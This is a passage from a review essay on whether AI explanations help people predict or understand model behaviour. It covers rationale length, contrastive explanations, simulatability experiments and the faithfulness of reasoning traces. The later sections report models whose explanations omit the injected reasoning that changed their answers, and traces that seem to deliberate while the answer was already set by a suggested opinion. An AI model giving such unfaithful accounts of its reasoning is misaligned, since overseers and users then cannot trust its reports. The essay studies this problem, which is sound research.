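Lage and colleagues' rules contained at most five new concepts, and accuracy didn't clearly fall, so the experiment didn't find a limit. It also put little strain on memory, because the rules stayed on the screen. Psychologists often cite a limit of about seven items for working memory, but an item can contain several parts. Lage and colleagues give the example of "CIAFBINSA", which is nine letters, or three items for anyone who recognises the agencies.

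For the same reason, a rationale's word count may be a poor measure of how much a reader has to keep in mind. "Supreme Court" is two words but probably one item for most readers, while a single unfamiliar medical term might take more effort to process than that whole phrase. This is an inference from research on memory, and neither Lage's nor Narayanan's team tested it on highlighted words.

Some methods already look for the fewest concepts instead of the fewest words or pixels. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough for an image classifier's label. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone is enough. They call such explanations "user-friendly" and found that a few short ones covered most of the images in a set. The times Lage and colleagues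 measured don't transfer directly to this case, because people already know what a harbour is, while participants in that study had to look up a new meaning for "windy".

### Shorter answers from software agents

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, compared shorter and longer explanations of what software agents do, where programmers describe the agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for doing one thing instead of another, so it can omit reasons that don't help distinguish the two.

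One of Winikoff's examples is an agent that takes its own staff card so that it can get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts:

- The agent wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- A colleague, Ann, was not in her office, where there was another coffee machine.
- The agent preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

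If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the contrastive explanation includes only that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use that one. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated agents, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same size once the full explanation had more than ten parts.

Winikoff then tested full and contrastive explanations on people and analysed 104 sets of answers. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions. They preferred the contrastive version in two situations and the full version in two, and had no clear preference in the other two.

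An explanation can be short because it omits what the reader wanted to know. In one of the situations where people preferred the full version, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation covered only why it had used the spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that people hadn't expected the robot to toss it.

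People trusted the systems more with the shorter, contrastive explanations than with the full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. But people rated the two kinds about equally for quality and level of detail, and they reported understanding the system better with the contrastive version in only one of the six situations. In two situations, people who saw a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw no explanation.

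It's hard to tell from this experiment whether brevity itself increased trust, because the shorter explanations also answered a more specific question. Winikoff considers both systems trustworthy, so higher trust counted as a good result. People didn't have to notice a mistake, and nobody tested whether they understood the systems as well as they thought they did.

Lage and colleagues report that, in research on computer advice for medical decisions, overly detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the advice too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this overreliance but lowered trust. If length can raise trust in one setting and lower it in another, a gain in trust is weak evidence that people are using an explanation well.

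### Satisfied but no more accurate

Domnich and colleagues studied which qualities make people satisfied with an explanation. They analysed ratings that 206 people had given to 30 explanations of how a different input would have changed a decision. An explanation of this type could be that a conference would have accepted a paper if it had been more novel. The main analysis excluded ten people who failed the quality checks. Satisfaction depended most on whether people thought the suggested change was possible and trusted that it would work. People were also more satisfied with explanations they found more complete.

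Domnich and colleagues describe complexity as largely independent of satisfaction, and conclude that more detail doesn't necessarily make people less satisfied. But people rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal. If people dislike both extremes equally, the correlation with satisfaction will be close to zero even when complexity matters a lot. In the paper's graphs, satisfied ratings cluster around 0 and dissatisfied ones appear more often at both ends. So the ratings are evidence against the idea that simpler is always better, but they don't show that complexity is unimportant.

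People also disagreed about the ideal level of complexity. Some found nearly every explanation too complex, while others found the same ones simple. Experience with machine learning and a medical background were related to how people rated explanations. Domnich and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors preferred the explanations with the most causes.

An explanation can improve people's satisfaction or their accuracy without improving the other. Domnich and colleagues discuss two earlier experiments with explanations based on changed inputs. In one, the explanations made people more satisfied and more trusting but didn't clearly help them predict what the system would do. In the other, they improved people's predictions without reliably increasing their confidence or trust. The experiments compared types of explanation, not lengths, but they show why a preference for short explanations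 wouldn't prove that people work better with them.

### What a penalty on length measures

Like Harding and colleagues' formula, Lei and colleagues' training objective balances a benefit against a penalty for length. The benefit in Harding and colleagues' formula is what the message does for the listener, while in Lei and colleagues' objective it is a lower prediction error for the encoder. If the encoder already predicts correctly from one word, a second word brings no benefit and adds to the penalty, even if it would have shown a person that the first word wasn't the only reason for the label.

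The length penalty has some basis, since extra text generally takes readers time to process. But in Lage and colleagues' experiment, one new concept took about as long as five or six extra rules, while repeating a condition took little time. If highlighted words behave similarly, a fixed penalty per word will be too high for easy words and too low for unfamiliar ones. To avoid the penalty, the model could also drop a familiar word that makes an unfamiliar one easier to understand.

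To set the charge properly, researchers would need to repeat an experiment like Shen and colleagues' and measure time as well as accuracy.

Even with those measurements, no single value of λ₁ would suit everyone, because readers differ in how much time they have and what they already know. A word that is redundant for one reader may be new information for another. For example, Dana's name was redundant only if Bob already suspected Dana.

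## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Nguyen's workers could usually guess a classifier's label for the review they were reading from ten highlighted words, but a highlighted word such as "terrific" reveals that label. Their success doesn't show that they could have predicted the label of the next review, or of the same review with a few words changed. Hase and Bansal were the first to test this kind of prediction while blocking the most obvious ways to get the answer without understanding the model.

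### Before and after

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course. In one task, a neural network had labelled single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In the other, a second network had used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the network's output on an altered input twice, before and after seeing an explanation of the original output.

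To keep students from succeeding just by giving the right answers, Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the network was wrong on half of them, and altered inputs so that the output had a 50% chance of changing. The students also had to answer every question. If they could have skipped some, a method whose explanations apply to very few inputs might have looked better than it was.

Each student saw explanations from one of five methods:

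- LIME lists five words or entries with a weight for each, positive or negative.
- Anchor gives a short rule. If the words in the rule are present, the network will very probably give the same output, whatever the other words are.
- Decision Boundary changes the input one step at a time until the output flips.
- Prototype is a network that labels an input by its similarity to known examples, and its explanation is the most similar example plus any important words.
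- Composite combines the other four.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. The last two columns regroup the same answers by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
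| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Without explanations, students correctly predicted the model's output 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on census records. No method produced a statistically significant gain on film reviews. Only two of the 20 comparisons were significant, LIME on census records and Prototype in the counterfactual test. At the 5% level, about one in 20 would look significant by chance, so even these two results needed to be replicated.

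The margins of error are wide, though, and Hase and Bansal urge caution. The effect of composite explanations on film reviews could be anywhere from a 7-point drop in accuracy to a 15-point gain. A 5-point gain would be useful, but this experiment would probably have missed it. The study therefore rules out large benefits on text for most of these methods, but not moderate ones. It may also overstate any benefit, because nobody took the second round without explanations and some of the improvement could come from seeing the same questions twice.

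*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes a similar attempt, also on film reviews. Each crowd worker read 60 reviews, 40 of them with explanations of a model's predictions, and guessed the model's output on the other 20. The explanations came from LIME or attention, or were chosen at random as a control. The explanations didn't definitively help people predict the output here either. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) proposes a more demanding task, in which people edit a text to lower the model's confidence in its label.

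### What a sufficient word leaves out

Of the five methods, Anchor comes closest to a shortest rationale, because its rule consists of a few words that are enough to keep the output the same. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the network labelled the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and Anchor's rule was the single word "bittersweet". The network labelled the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative.

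After seeing explanations from the various methods, only 7 of 13 students predicted the change. Anchor's rule applies to sentences that contain "bittersweet", and the altered sentence doesn't contain it. A student might correctly guess that removing the word would turn the label negative, but the rule doesn't support that guess, because the remaining words might also have been enough for a positive label. Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods will need to distinguish what is sufficient for an output from what is necessary.

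LIME did better on another sentence, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the network had surprisingly labelled positive. The altered version began "Mostly just bothers" and kept "funny" and "moment". LIME gave those two words positive weights and "sucks" a small negative one. From these weights, a student could work out that replacing "sucks" with another negative word would change little and the label would stay positive. Among students with LIME or Prototype explanations, correct answers rose from three to five out of six. The number of answers is tiny, but the example illustrates how signed weights can be more useful than a plain word list of about the same length.

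LIME's explanations also failed on the "bittersweet" sentence, where all five words had weights close to zero. Students gave LIME the highest average rating on film reviews, 4.78 out of 7, although it raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point. Hase and Bansal estimate that when a student rated an explanation of a film review 5 instead of 4, the chance of a correct prediction changed by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

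The students couldn't look back at the examples during the forward test, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. This may be why Prototype helped only in the counterfactual test, where the explanation stayed on the screen. The altered sentences in that test also contained unnatural phrases, such as "vibrant with devoid events", so it partly measured how well people could predict a network's output on nonsense.

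### Rules stated in words

A self-explanation can do something that highlighted words can't, which is to state a general rule. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this into a measure. They had language models write follow-up questions to an explained answer, asked people what answer the explanation implied for each one, and compared this with what the model actually answered:

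precision = follow-ups where the model gives the implied answer / follow-ups where the explanation implies an answer

Suppose a model's explanation implies answers to six of ten follow-up questions, and the model gives the implied answer to five of those six. Precision is then 5/6, or 83%, because the other four questions don't count. A separate measure, generality, is higher when the questions with implied answers differ more from one another. The explanation "Humans do not consume meat" would score higher on generality than "Muslims do not consume pork".

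People can disagree about what an explanation implies. When one explanation compared the average lifespans of monkeys and humans, some readers thought it implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" because the same kind of comparison would settle that question. Others thought it didn't, because it mentioned neither turtles nor sharks. Chen and colleagues told people to judge what an explanation logically implied, using their own common sense to fill gaps.

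They applied the measure to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4 it was 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained its answer afterwards. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Morocco rarely eat pork and a BLT contains bacon. Readers would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that pork belly is not hard to find.

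Precision detects bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision dropped from 83% to 38%. But among four explanations of the same answer, the ones that people rated as more plausible, meaning more factual and logical, were no more precise (the correlation was about 0.02). Two people's plausibility ratings of the same explanations correlated at about 0.38, so noise in the ratings can't account for the lack of correlation. Chen and colleagues warn that training a model to produce explanations people approve of may not make the model more predictable.

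Precision doesn't measure whether the explanations helped, because Chen and colleagues didn't have anyone make predictions without one. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 usually answers correctly might have predicted most of its answers. Mayne and colleagues raise another problem with follow-up questions of this kind. One explanation compared the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the follow-up asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't cover.

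### Twenty-eight volunteers

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. They recruited 28 students, most of whom used language models often but knew little about research on explanations. The students saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. Later they did the same task while also seeing GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Each time, they rated their confidence and wrote down how they had reached their prediction.

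The follow-up questions came from seven sources. Language models wrote three of the sets freely. For the other four, Hong and Roth changed the original question in a controlled way, for instance by replacing "all" with "some". Each row of the table covers 100 questions.

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
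| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Changed condition | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Added fact | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Replaced word | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Changed quantity or degree | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| Overall, as published | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

Hong and Roth describe this as a modest and uneven improvement. They give no confidence interval or significance test, but the table allows a rough check. The rows add up to 430 correct answers out of 700 without explanations and 445 with them, a gain of about 2.1 points. If two separate groups of people had given the answers, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, which is larger than the gain.

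The comparison could be more sensitive than that because the same volunteers answered both times. A net gain of 15 correct answers would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 60 of the 700 answers had switched between right and wrong, in either direction. Even that threshold assumes the answers were independent, which they weren't, because 28 people gave all of them. So we can't tell from the published figures whether the gain was more than noise. Hong and Roth acknowledge that the study was too small to detect small effects reliably.

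The explanations also helped least on the questions where people's predictions were least accurate. On follow-ups written by language models, people were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, and explanations didn't change this. On questions that changed a condition, they did worse than guessing, with or without an explanation. In one example, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the follow-up asked whether they could if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. GPT-4 had explained that the Oscars and pins differ in shape and weight, which suggests that it would now answer "yes", but also that the game would damage the Oscars, which suggests that it would still answer "no".

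People's confidence that they could predict GPT-4 rose a lot with explanations, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their predictions were at best slightly better. This is worrying for anyone who uses explanations to decide when to rely on a model.

The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it contained a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up. For example, one explanation mentioned that the US National School Lunch Program provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, so a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would not consider lunch guaranteed for most students. Explanations seemed not to help when the follow-up changed something they had left out. A volunteer who was asked about a dealer buying a Boeing 737-800 under new conditions found only one relevant phrase in the explanation, "if all conditions align", and was unsure how to interpret it.

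Hong and Roth report that some explanations led people to abandon correct predictions by including persuasive details that don't determine the model's next answer. In one example, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

### Eighteen models, five predictors

A month later, Mayne and colleagues reported much larger gains, but with language models making the predictions. They used seven datasets. Six consist of records, such as patients' test results or employees' job details, which they rewrote as short descriptions. The seventh consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the six sets of records, each altered input was another real record that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoids nonsense sentences and questions about the weight of a dollar bill.

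For each of 7,000 pairs, five smaller language models predicted the explained model's answer to the altered input, with and without its self-explanation. Mayne and colleagues then calculated the normalized simulatability gain:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest improvement possible. A rise from 50% to 55% closes a tenth of the gap to perfect prediction, while a rise from 90% to 95% closes half of it. A normalized gain of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative value means they misled the predictors on balance. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the normalized gain was 9.55/27.5, or about 35%.

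All 18 explained models had positive gains, from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Beyond a modest size, bigger models didn't reliably produce better explanations. Gains also varied widely by task, averaging 43% on diabetes records but 6% on the self-driving dilemmas, where several small models had negative gains, including −30% for one Gemma model.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading it. Between 6% and 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model, including GPT-5.2's principle of "not taking active measures". The label may be too strong for some of the others, since the definition includes cases where all five predictors would also have been wrong without the explanation.

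Part of the average gain also comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect change. When the explained model's answer stayed the same, Mayne and colleagues' predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one. Many of Hong and Roth's volunteers had the opposite tendency and assumed that the model would repeat its answer. An explanation that mainly convinces readers the answer will stay the same would have helped Mayne and colleagues' predictors more than these volunteers.

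Explanations helped stronger predictors less. The two best improved by about 5 points and the other three by 11 or 12, because the two best were already right nearly 80% of the time without explanations. For the Qwen models, explanations averaging 135 words improved predictions more than the models' own reasoning traces, which averaged 722 words. Length may not be the cause, since Mayne and colleagues asked for the important features in the explanations but not in the traces.

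### Does a model know something about itself?

A self-explanation might help only because it describes the problem sensibly, in which case a sensible description from any source would help as much. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If a model has privileged knowledge of its own reasons, its own explanation should make what it does next easier to predict than the replacement does.

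In all five families, the normalized gain was slightly higher with a model's own explanations than with borrowed ones. For the GPT-5 family, it was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones, a difference of 4.3 points. The difference was between 1.7 and 3.0 points in the other families, and it was statistically significant in all five.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's listed the low salary, entry-level job, age and education. In the altered record, the employee had been there longer and had more education, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's answer when they had that model's explanation, but were wrong when they had the other model's.

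So self-explanations contain some information that an outside observer lacks. But explanations borrowed from a different model provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, depending on the family. Predictors were helped mostly by a reasonable account of why someone might give that answer, which a different model could supply just as well.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth's later paper, has a comparable result for questions about a passage. When Llama reasoned step by step before answering, its reasoning improved another model's predictions of Llama's next answer by 24 points. The same text improved predictions of other models' answers by 18 points on average, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama. In one published example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never refers to an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the next question was when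 that office was founded. The predictor could use that fact to infer how almost any competent model would respond.

Short explanations that the models wrote after answering raised accuracy by only 3 to 4 points in that experiment. Making an explanation more fluent also helped little. Having a language model rewrite the top-ranked evidence as a smooth sentence raised accuracy by about 2 points, far less than naming the most important sentence in a fixed template did.

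Other evidence on tabular data is less favourable to self-explanations. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) compares language models' predictions with the decision rules given in their explanations, by drawing the boundary that each rule implies. The predictions often don't match the rules. This is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' results, because explanations can improve predictions of a model's behaviour on average even if many of them misstate its rule.

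### People and models as readers

Both studies from early 2026 report that self-explanations help, but by very different amounts. Applying Mayne and colleagues' formula to the human results puts them on one scale. The figures for Hase and Bansal are approximate because they are based on the average starting accuracy of all students on each task.

| Readers | Explanations | Task | Accuracy without | Gain | Normalized gain |
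|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 volunteers | GPT-4's own | Yes-or-no questions | 61.4% | 2.0 points | 5% |
| Students | LIME | Film reviews | 62.7% | 1.0 point | 3% |
| Students | LIME | Census records | 70.7% | 11.3 points | 38% |
| Five language models | GPT-5.2's own | Records and dilemmas | 72.5% | 9.6 points | 35% |

Perhaps the explanations contain the information people need, but people don't extract it. To use an explanation, a reader has to identify the model's criterion, ignore persuasive details and apply the criterion to a new case. A language model may do this more consistently than a volunteer working through dozens of questions. If so, a self-explanation could be quite faithful and still not help most people understand the model.

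However, the type of task may matter more than the type of reader. In the table, students given LIME explanations of census records gained about as much as the language models did, and Mayne and colleagues' seven datasets include the same census data. A census record has around ten features, so an explanation can cover most of those that matter. Open questions and film reviews have no such fixed list. On short stories about social stereotypes, Mayne and colleagues found a normalized gain of only 3% for one model's explanations and 9% for another's, even though language models were still making the predictions.

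Hong and Roth also gave their questions to language models. With GPT-4's explanations, GPT-4.1's score improved by an average of 17 points. Most of this gain came from declining to answer less often. Declining counted as wrong, and the volunteers always had to choose. On the questions GPT-4.1 did answer, its accuracy rose by only 2.6 points on average, close to the volunteers' 2.0. That figure probably understates the benefit, since the extra questions it answered may have been harder, but the apparent gap between people and models on this task is largely due to how declined questions were scored.

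*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) directly compares people and a model reading the same kind of explanations, but on a different task. Participants decided whether a person or a language model had written a short post. Each post came with hints from a language model, in the form "Look for ...", which pointed out features of the text but gave no verdict. People were right 51.3% of the time, while a language model simulating a participant was right 76.4% of the time with the same kind of hints.

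Shu and colleagues suspect that the model could already recognise machine-written text without the hints, so this result may not mean that people failed to use information in them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in prediction tests, where language models often relied on their own knowledge of the task and barely used the explanations.

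Shu and colleagues then trained a model to write hints that lead people to the right decision, using more than 21,000 earlier decisions as a guide to how people respond. In a new experiment, people with these hints were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for people who saw only the post. When the hints were trained on a language model's simulated decisions instead, people were right 55.2% of the time. Hints trained on what people preferred to read did no better than those trained on simulated decisions. So explanations can help people more when they are designed around how people use them.

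It is less clear how the new hints worked. For machine-written posts, 81% of the new hints pointed to features that readers associate with machines, compared with less than 40% for every other method. The hints may have helped mainly by conveying the model's verdict without stating it, much as "terrific" revealed the label to Nguyen's workers. Everyone who received the new hints had them for every post, so the result doesn't show whether they could have judged the next post without one.

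## Can people tell from a reasoning trace how the model reached its answer?

A reasoning trace gives readers much more text than a few highlighted words. It can run to hundreds or thousands of words, in full sentences that seem to follow from one another. If readable text were enough for understanding, people would be able to tell from a trace how the model reached its answer.

A reasoning trace can show people how the model reached its answer only if the trace affects the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a trace can seem to lead to an answer that the model took directly from the question. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether traces affect answers by inserting snippets of invented reasoning into the traces of three models. The snippets reliably changed the models' answers, so the text of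 a trace does influence what comes after it. But when the researchers asked the models to explain the changed answers, more than 90% of the explanations did not mention the most extreme snippets.

### Which sentence led to which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify the connections inside a trace. They count each sentence as a step. A later sentence depends on an earlier one if the model writes something different in its place once the earlier one is gone:

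*s*ᶜ → *s*ᵗ if and only if *M*(*q*, all sentences before *s*ᵗ) ≉ *M*(*q*, the same sentences without *s*ᶜ)

Here *q* is the question, *s*ᵗ is the later sentence, *s*ᶜ is the earlier one, *M* is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means that two sentences differ in meaning.

To apply this definition, Levy and colleagues deleted one sentence, kept all the others and had the model generate the later sentence again. The model always chose the most likely next token, so random variation couldn't cause a difference. They never deleted the sentence just before the later one, because the model would then have written the deleted sentence again. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. Scores of 2 or less counted as a change, scores of 8 or more counted as no change, and they excluded the scores in between.

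The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, two open-weight reasoning models, as they solved 15 school maths problems. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. Part of the way through, the trace contains the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to decide which of four earlier sentences the model had needed in order to write it:

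- **A:** "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- **B:** a restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint
- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- **D:** "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it is the only option that mentions 60 metres. Without C, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find", and participants saw this new beginning as a hint. Without B, the model still wrote that each sprint is 60 metres, presumably because the question also gave that figure.

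Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions of this kind, with bonuses for the best scores. They averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. A scientific background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference.

The average hides a large gap between the two models. People picked the right sentence 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so they learned something from them, but only 20.9% of the time on Qwen's, slightly less often than if they had guessed.

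Levy and colleagues also checked whether a group does better than an individual. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy of these choices as 42%, and the main text gives 40%. The correct figure must be 40%, or 10 out of 25, because 42% of 25 isn't a whole number.

The most popular choice was also right 40% of the time over the whole test. If that covers all 50 questions, the group got 20 right, and guessing would do that well only about once in 70 attempts. The group therefore picked up some real connections, but its choice was no more reliable when agreement was strong.

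### Wording or reasoning?

The test may measure how a model words its next sentence more than how it reasons. In the sprint problem, removing C delayed the statement about 60 metres, but the model may have made it just one sentence later and still reached the same total. Both models solved all 15 problems, and the test didn't check whether any deletion changed a final answer.

Several of the published questions support the objection. In a problem about a dance class, the model wrote "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." After a deletion, the new sentence began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25", which looks like another way of doing the same calculation. In a problem about the price of glasses, the model wrote "Wait, is that right?" after working out the total. That check disappeared when Levy and colleagues deleted the opening words, "Okay, let's see." The effect is real, but nobody could have inferred it from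 what the sentences mean.

The objection doesn't explain all the mistakes, though. The scoring was based on meaning and excluded borderline cases, and some of the mistakes concerned sentences with real content. In a problem about a house whose value rises by 150%, the model wrote "Wait, 100% increase is doubling." Most people assumed the model got this from the last place they had read it, an earlier sentence saying that a 100% increase would double the value. Deleting that sentence had no effect, but deleting a restatement of the problem did have one.

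Repetition makes such mistakes likely. If a fact appears in the question and twice in the trace, deleting one copy may have no effect even if the answer depends on it. Likewise, deleting a highlighted word from a review may have no effect if the review contains four others like it. So the experiment is good evidence that people can't tell which sentences influence the text of a trace, but weaker evidence that they can't tell which facts the answer depends on.

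### Steps that change the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid much of this problem by measuring a step's effect on the final answer instead of the next sentence. They stop a trace just before a step and have the model finish it 50 times, then do the same just after the step. The difference is the step's importance, which they call its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

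advantage = chance of the final answer after the step − chance of the final answer before it

The "final answer" here is the one the model gave in the original trace, whether right or wrong. A continuation counts if it ends in that answer, even if the wording differs.

In one geometry problem, the model stopped twice to check its work. It first wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and the chance that it would reach its eventual answer didn't change. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A" and found a wrong sign. The chance then rose from about 52% (26 of 50 continuations) to about 94% (47 of 50).

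Du and colleagues think a reader can't tell from the text alone which of the two sentences mattered more. That is a little too strong, since the second names a specific point and a careful reader might give it more weight. But traces contain many specific suspicions that lead nowhere, and nothing in the second sentence shows that it almost settled the answer.

Du and colleagues tested how well language models could identify the consequential steps in a reasoning trace from its text. A step counted as consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the answer by more than 10 percentage points. No people took part, so the results don't directly show how well a human reader could do this.

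Most of the traces in this test came from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with its longer reasoning mode switched off. Fewer than 2% of the steps in the main test set were consequential. Even a perfect judge couldn't get a perfect score, because 50 continuations give only an estimate. Du and colleagues therefore calculated the best score possible given this uncertainty. The best judge without special training reached about a ninth of that score on the main test set and a sixth on another.

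Training the judges on thousands of measured steps helped, but mostly for traces that ended in a wrong answer. The next table shows how many of the steps the trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential.

| Final answer of the trace | Trained judges | Best possible, given the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55% to 60% | 61% to 62% |
| Right | 8% to 16% | 72% |

Du and colleagues suggest that the consequential step may be easier to find when the model is wrong, because it is often the one that states the final answer. When the model was right, even the trained judges mostly failed to find the steps that led to its answer.

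Some traces may have no decisive step. When Qwen3-1.7B used its longer reasoning mode, 61% of its responses were more likely than not to end correctly at every point, starting with the first step. No single step was decisive in these responses, because the model would probably have reached the answer by another route. This doesn't mean that the model could have skipped the reasoning, since every continuation included more of it. Du and colleagues give the example of a logic problem that a strong model always solves, whatever point it continues from. A step in the calculation can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero.

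A readable trace can also have almost no effect on the answer. Du and colleagues asked the same model to judge 100 personal disputes. Without any suggestion, 58% of its traces contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt included a sentence suggesting what an expert thought, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. In the other traces, the model still appeared to weigh the case, but the outcome was nearly fixed before the first sentence.

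People often disagree about which step of a reasoning trace matters most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 with the reasoning laid out in six ways, such as a plain sequence of steps or a plan followed by its execution. Participants chose the step that led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

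The same people were good at finding errors in plain traces. When Lim and colleagues inserted an error into a plain sequence of steps, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time, compared with only 57.1% for the plan-first format, which slightly more people preferred overall. Plain traces can therefore help people check an argument, but people can find a mistake by comparing the text with itself and the problem, without knowing how the model reached its answer. The researchers had added these errors afterwards, so the model had never relied on them.

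### What readers think of raw traces and summaries

Companies often show users a summary instead of the full trace. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of reasoning text, using questions about overlapping events in people's lives. One question in the dataset is where else Morus Hasratyan worked while he was at Haigazian University. The list of facts shows that it was the History Museum of Armenia.

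- **Raw traces** were the full text that DeepSeek R1 wrote before answering.
- **Summaries** came from a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, which had to condense each raw trace to less than 100 words.
- **After-the-fact explanations** also came from GPT-4o-mini, which received the question, the trace and the correct answer.
- **Verifiably correct traces** came from a program that stated how the events overlapped in time and which fact answered the question.

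Each of 100 people saw only one kind, with five questions and answers, and rated it from 1 to 5. The paper calls the figures below medians, but the decimals suggest they are averages.

| Rating | Raw R1 trace | Summary | After-the-fact explanation | Verifiably correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
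| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
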